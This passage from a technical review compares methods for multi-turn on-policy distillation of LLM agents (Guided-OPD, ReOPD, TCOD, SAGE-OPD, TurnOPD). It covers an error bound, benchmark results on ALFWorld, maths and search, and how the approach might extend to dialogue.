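Averaged over the three students, Guided-OPD improved on plain distillation by a relative 21.1% in score and 25.5% in success rate. For the smallest student, the relative gains were 35.3% and 32.8%. Its larger relative gain in success rate comes from its low starting point, since the three students' success rates rose by similar amounts (3.7, 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points). Its gain in score was the largest in both relative and absolute terms.

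The teacher scored 41.4 and succeeded in only 27.7% of tasks. On ScienceWorld, it succeeded in 7.25%. Its guidance was evidently far from perfect even on familiar histories, so it is harder to attribute the problems in late turns to unfamiliarity alone.

Withdrawing the teacher seems to matter as much as introducing it. When Li and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.75 throughout, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score, which includes partial credit, was 35.9, higher than with plain distillation. But it completed only 14.8% of tasks, compared with 16.1% for plain distillation. They argue that a student with constant help never learns to recover without it. However, they report no spread between training runs, and the success rates differ by only 1.3 points.

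### Replaying the teacher's histories

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, went further and replaced the student's histories with recorded ones. Their method, ReOPD, works like this:

1. Save the runs that the teacher produces while it learns the task through reinforcement learning, including the tools' responses.
2. Pick a saved run and a step in it, choosing early steps more often.
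3. Give the student everything that happened before that step and have it write the next action.
4. Have the teacher supply its probabilities for each word of that action, and train the student on them.
5. Discard the action without executing it, and pick another step.

This is close to "last-turn, mixed" in the earlier table, because the history is recorded and the current model writes the reply. However, the recorded history can end at any step, and word-by-word comparison with the teacher replaces the reward. No tool has to run during training, although the teacher still has to process every new action.

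The chance of picking step $t$ is proportional to $0.6^t$, so in a five-step run the first step gets 43% of the training and the fifth gets 6%.

### Two ways for the training histories to be wrong

Liao and colleagues derive a bound that shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a method. Let $f_h(s)$ be the student's loss at history $s$ measured against an ideal target, and $g_h(s)$ its loss measured against the teacher. The student should do well on the histories it will reach, so the goal is a low average of $f_h$ over $d_h^{\pi}$, the distribution of its own histories at turn $h$. Training instead lowers the average of $g_h$ over some other distribution of histories, $\rho_h$.

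Adding and subtracting the average of $f_h$ over the training histories splits the difference into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_h^{\pi}}[f_h]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_h}[g_h]=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d_h^{\pi}}[f_h]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_h}[f_h]\Big)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_h}[f_h-g_h]$$

The first part uses the same loss on two sets of histories. If that loss never exceeds $B$ in size, the part is at most $B$ times the distance between the two distributions, on the scale from 0 to 2 used earlier. The second part uses the same histories and two different targets. Summing over turns gives

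$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(B\,\big\|d_h^{\pi}-\rho_h\big\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_h}\big|f_h-g_h\big|\Big)$$

The first term is large when the training histories are unlike the student's, and the second is large when the teacher gives poor guidance on the histories it receives. Plain on-policy distillation sets the first term to zero but does not control the second. Replaying the teacher's runs does roughly the reverse, keeping the second term small but leaving the first uncontrolled.

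As a made-up example, suppose $B=1$, the two models' histories differ by 0.4 at the fifth turn, and the teacher's error on its own histories is 0.05. Recorded histories then contribute $0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45$ to the bound. Self-generated histories have the lower bound if the teacher's error on the student's histories is 0.2, but recorded histories do if that error is 0.6.

The bound compares two training objectives, so it doesn't predict the finished student's accuracy. Because it also contains an ideal target that nobody has, the teacher's error can't be measured directly. The bound gives little support for favouring early steps, because the ideal objective counts every turn equally.

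The case for the 0.6 is more informal. If the student is on average 0.6 times as likely as the teacher to take each recorded step, it is only 0.13 times as likely to reproduce the first four. Liao and colleagues measured this ratio and found that it shrinks with depth. However, their exact formula uses the ratio to favour some histories over others at the same step, whereas the simplified version uses it to favour early steps over late ones. The experimental results support the schedule better than this argument does. Students did best when training drew mainly on early steps, and a moderate decay beat giving every step the same weight.

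### When recorded histories win

Liao and colleagues tested ReOPD on maths problems with access to Python and on questions that require searching Wikipedia. The last two rows of the table give results for a single student that learned both tasks together from two separate teachers. All figures are average accuracy in per cent, and the second column also includes the teacher's accuracy.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Plain on-policy distillation | ReOPD |
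|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4B (55.5) | 4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Maths | 8B (49.9) | 4B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Maths | 30B (62.7) | 4B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Maths | 30B (62.7) | 8B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B (40.4) | 4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8B (41.0) | 4B | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| Maths, joint training | 4B (55.5) | 4B | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Search, joint training | 4B (40.4) | 4B | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Training on recorded histories worked better than training on self-generated ones in maths and equally well in search. According to Liao and colleagues, recorded histories work better when the gap between teacher and student is wide, because the student then generates histories on which the teacher is unreliable. When the gap is small, the teacher remains reliable and the source of the history hardly matters.

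The results fit this only loosely. The 4-billion-parameter student gained 2.1, 2.7 and 1.4 points with successively larger teachers, so the largest teacher, which was also the most accurate, produced the smallest gain. The advantage in maths also disappeared in joint training, even though the teacher and the size of the student were the same. About half of the 2.7-point gain comes from a single test of 30 problems. A simpler difference between the tasks is length. The models could call Python up to 16 times but search only four times, so histories had less opportunity to diverge in the search tasks.

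Another experiment more directly supports the idea of teacher reliability. Liao and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter teacher but took the recorded histories from other models. Students trained on histories from larger or stronger models did worse than students trained on the teacher's own. Kakade and Langford's advice to start from situations a good policy reaches would suggest the opposite. The teacher may judge actions best in situations it would have created itself. However, the other models' histories may also have been less like the student's, which would increase the first term of the bound as well.

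The stage of the teacher's training that the histories came from made little difference. Histories from all stages of its reinforcement learning gave a maths score of 53.7%, and histories from the finished teacher gave 53.4%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's saved runs, where the teacher wrote both the history and the reply, scored 46.1% in maths with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, 11.1 points below ReOPD. Moving from ReOPD to fully self-generated histories lowered the score by 2.1 points. Having the student write its own reply, with the teacher's probabilities as the target, therefore helped far more than having it write the history, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean because ReOPD also favours early steps. Gao and colleagues' DPO and REBEL results likewise improved more from self-written final replies than from self-generated histories.

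ReOPD was at least four times faster per rollout than plain distillation, which needed 32 parallel processes to run Python, or 80 gigabytes of graphics memory for the search system. ReOPD needed neither. If there are no saved runs from reinforcement learning, the teacher has to generate the histories first, but ReOPD was still more than twice as fast with that time included. Part of the speed-up comes from generating less text, because the student writes only one action in a ReOPD rollout and every action in an ordinary one. ReOPD still matched plain distillation's accuracy after the same number of updates, which suggests that many of the later actions in ordinary rollouts teach the student little.

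### Rationing the teacher's corrections

The other three methods use the student's own histories, at least by the end of training, and change how much weight the teacher's corrections get. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the third method. Its team is separate from TurnOPD's, though the first authors share a surname.

| Method | What it changes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| TCOD | how many turns count | the student plays only a few turns at first, and more as training goes on |
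| SAGE-OPD | when to trust the teacher | each turn gets a weight based on the teacher's verdict and confidence |
| TurnOPD | where the effort goes | shorter rollouts, and a growing share of the loss for late turns |

**TCOD** comes in two versions. In the forward version, the student at first plays only the opening turn of each task, and the limit rises by one turn every two training steps. In the backward version, a saved successful run by the teacher at first supplies all but the last few turns, which the student plays. The student's share then grows until it plays from the start. The backward version follows the logic of Kakade and Langford's row of states, where a learner first needs to start near the goal.

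With a teacher trained on ALFWorld, the forward version raised a 3-billion-parameter student's success in unfamiliar rooms from 60.5% to 79.2%. Training also took nearly a third less time because the early rollouts were short.

Wang and colleagues also report that students surpassed the teacher on 121 hard tasks, with success rates of up to 20.7% against the teacher's 6.6%. But the researchers had selected these tasks because the teacher failed them in ten attempts, which puts the teacher at a disadvantage. Plain distillation also beat the teacher on these tasks, with 13.2%.

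In **SAGE-OPD**, the teacher uses each action and the environment's response to label the action "skip" (weight 0), "weak" (0.5) or "strong" (1). "Skip" means the action is acceptable, and a clearly failed action automatically counts as "strong". The method multiplies this weight by the average probability the teacher gives its most likely next word, so corrections count for less when the teacher's confidence is low. It then rescales the loss to its usual size.

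Plain distillation penalises a student for doing something sensible in words the teacher wouldn't have used. The labels address this weakness, which is unrelated to unfamiliar histories.

In its best case, SAGE-OPD raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 61.9% to 70.1%. These percentages correspond to 83 and 94 successes in 134 tasks, a difference that chance could produce. For the other three pairs of models, the success rate changed by 5.2, 2.2 and −1.0 points. In two of the four pairs, the labels alone did better than the full method.

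TurnOPD's analysis suggests a reason for caution about SAGE-OPD's confidence weight. A teacher that continues a student's loop may assign a very high probability to the next word. SAGE-OPD would then give the teacher's correction nearly full weight when it is least useful.

**TurnOPD** addresses an imbalance in the distillation loss. Plain distillation weights every word equally, and early turns have larger divergences. On ALFWorld, the deepest third of the turns accounted for only 3.6% to 4.5% of the loss. TurnOPD gradually shifts from equal weight per word to equal weight per turn. If an opening turn has 300 words and four later turns have 50 each, the opening's weight falls from 60% to 20%. TurnOPD also runs occasional full-length probes to decide how long ordinary rollouts should be, and cuts off late turns that few runs reach or that carry little signal.

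With a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, accuracy after the same number of steps rose from 83.0% to 86.3%, and 100 steps took 1.93 hours instead of 4.42. Most of the speedup came from shorter rollouts, and the accuracy gain came from reweighting the loss.

ReOPD improved its students by emphasising early steps, but TurnOPD did so by emphasising later ones, so training more on early turns is not a general rule. The two results are compatible because late histories in ReOPD come from the teacher and are increasingly unlike what the student would produce, while those in TurnOPD come from the student itself.

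It is also hard to rank the methods across papers, because their results for plain distillation differed so much. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, plain distillation's reported success or accuracy was 0.3% in TCOD, about 25% in Guided-OPD, around 60% in SAGE-OPD with its smaller teacher, and 83% in TurnOPD. The teachers, prompts and training settings all differed. The collapse to 0.3% in TCOD did not recur in Guided-OPD, which used a very similar teacher and the same training software. When SAGE-OPD reran TCOD's method, it did worse than plain distillation in unfamiliar rooms for three of the four pairs of models.

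### From tools to conversation

All five papers use games, shops, search engines or Python, and none tests distillation in conversations with people. This matters because people respond to a model's mistakes differently from tools. When a model tries something impossible in ALFWorld, the game returns "Nothing happens", which clearly and harmlessly signals failure, but a pupil given a wrong equation may copy it down and build on it.

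The two-term bound also applies to dialogue, since its derivation doesn't depend on tools. A self-generated history removes the mismatch for the student and may create one for the teacher. The warning about divergence should also apply, and it probably matters more in dialogue. There are usually many good ways to phrase a reply to a person, so a teacher can assign low probability to the student's words even when nothing is wrong with them.

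These papers don't test whether a teacher's judgement gets worse over the turns of a dialogue. A large chat model may have seen so many confused conversations in training that a weaker model's mistakes hardly affect its judgement. Or a user who has accepted a false statement may make the history more misleading than any error message could. The takeover test would also work here, by letting the teacher finish the student's conversation from turn 5 and comparing the result with a conversation the teacher held from the start.

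Like last-turn training, ReOPD would need no simulated user in dialogue. A developer could replay a strong model's conversations with real people and have the student write single replies within them. But those people reacted to the teacher, so the student would never encounter a user confused by the student's own mistake. Relying on the teacher's histories did no visible harm in the tool tasks, perhaps because a strong model also runs into failed searches and broken code. Practice may matter more for learning to repair misunderstandings the student has caused than for learning to recover from these tool failures.

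MAIGO gives its teacher a cleaned history, which also hides the student's mistake. Guided-OPD would keep the mistake in the history and could add a competent turn after it. It would need a live or simulated user to respond, so the history would again contain the student's errors and, if the user is simulated, the simulator's errors too.
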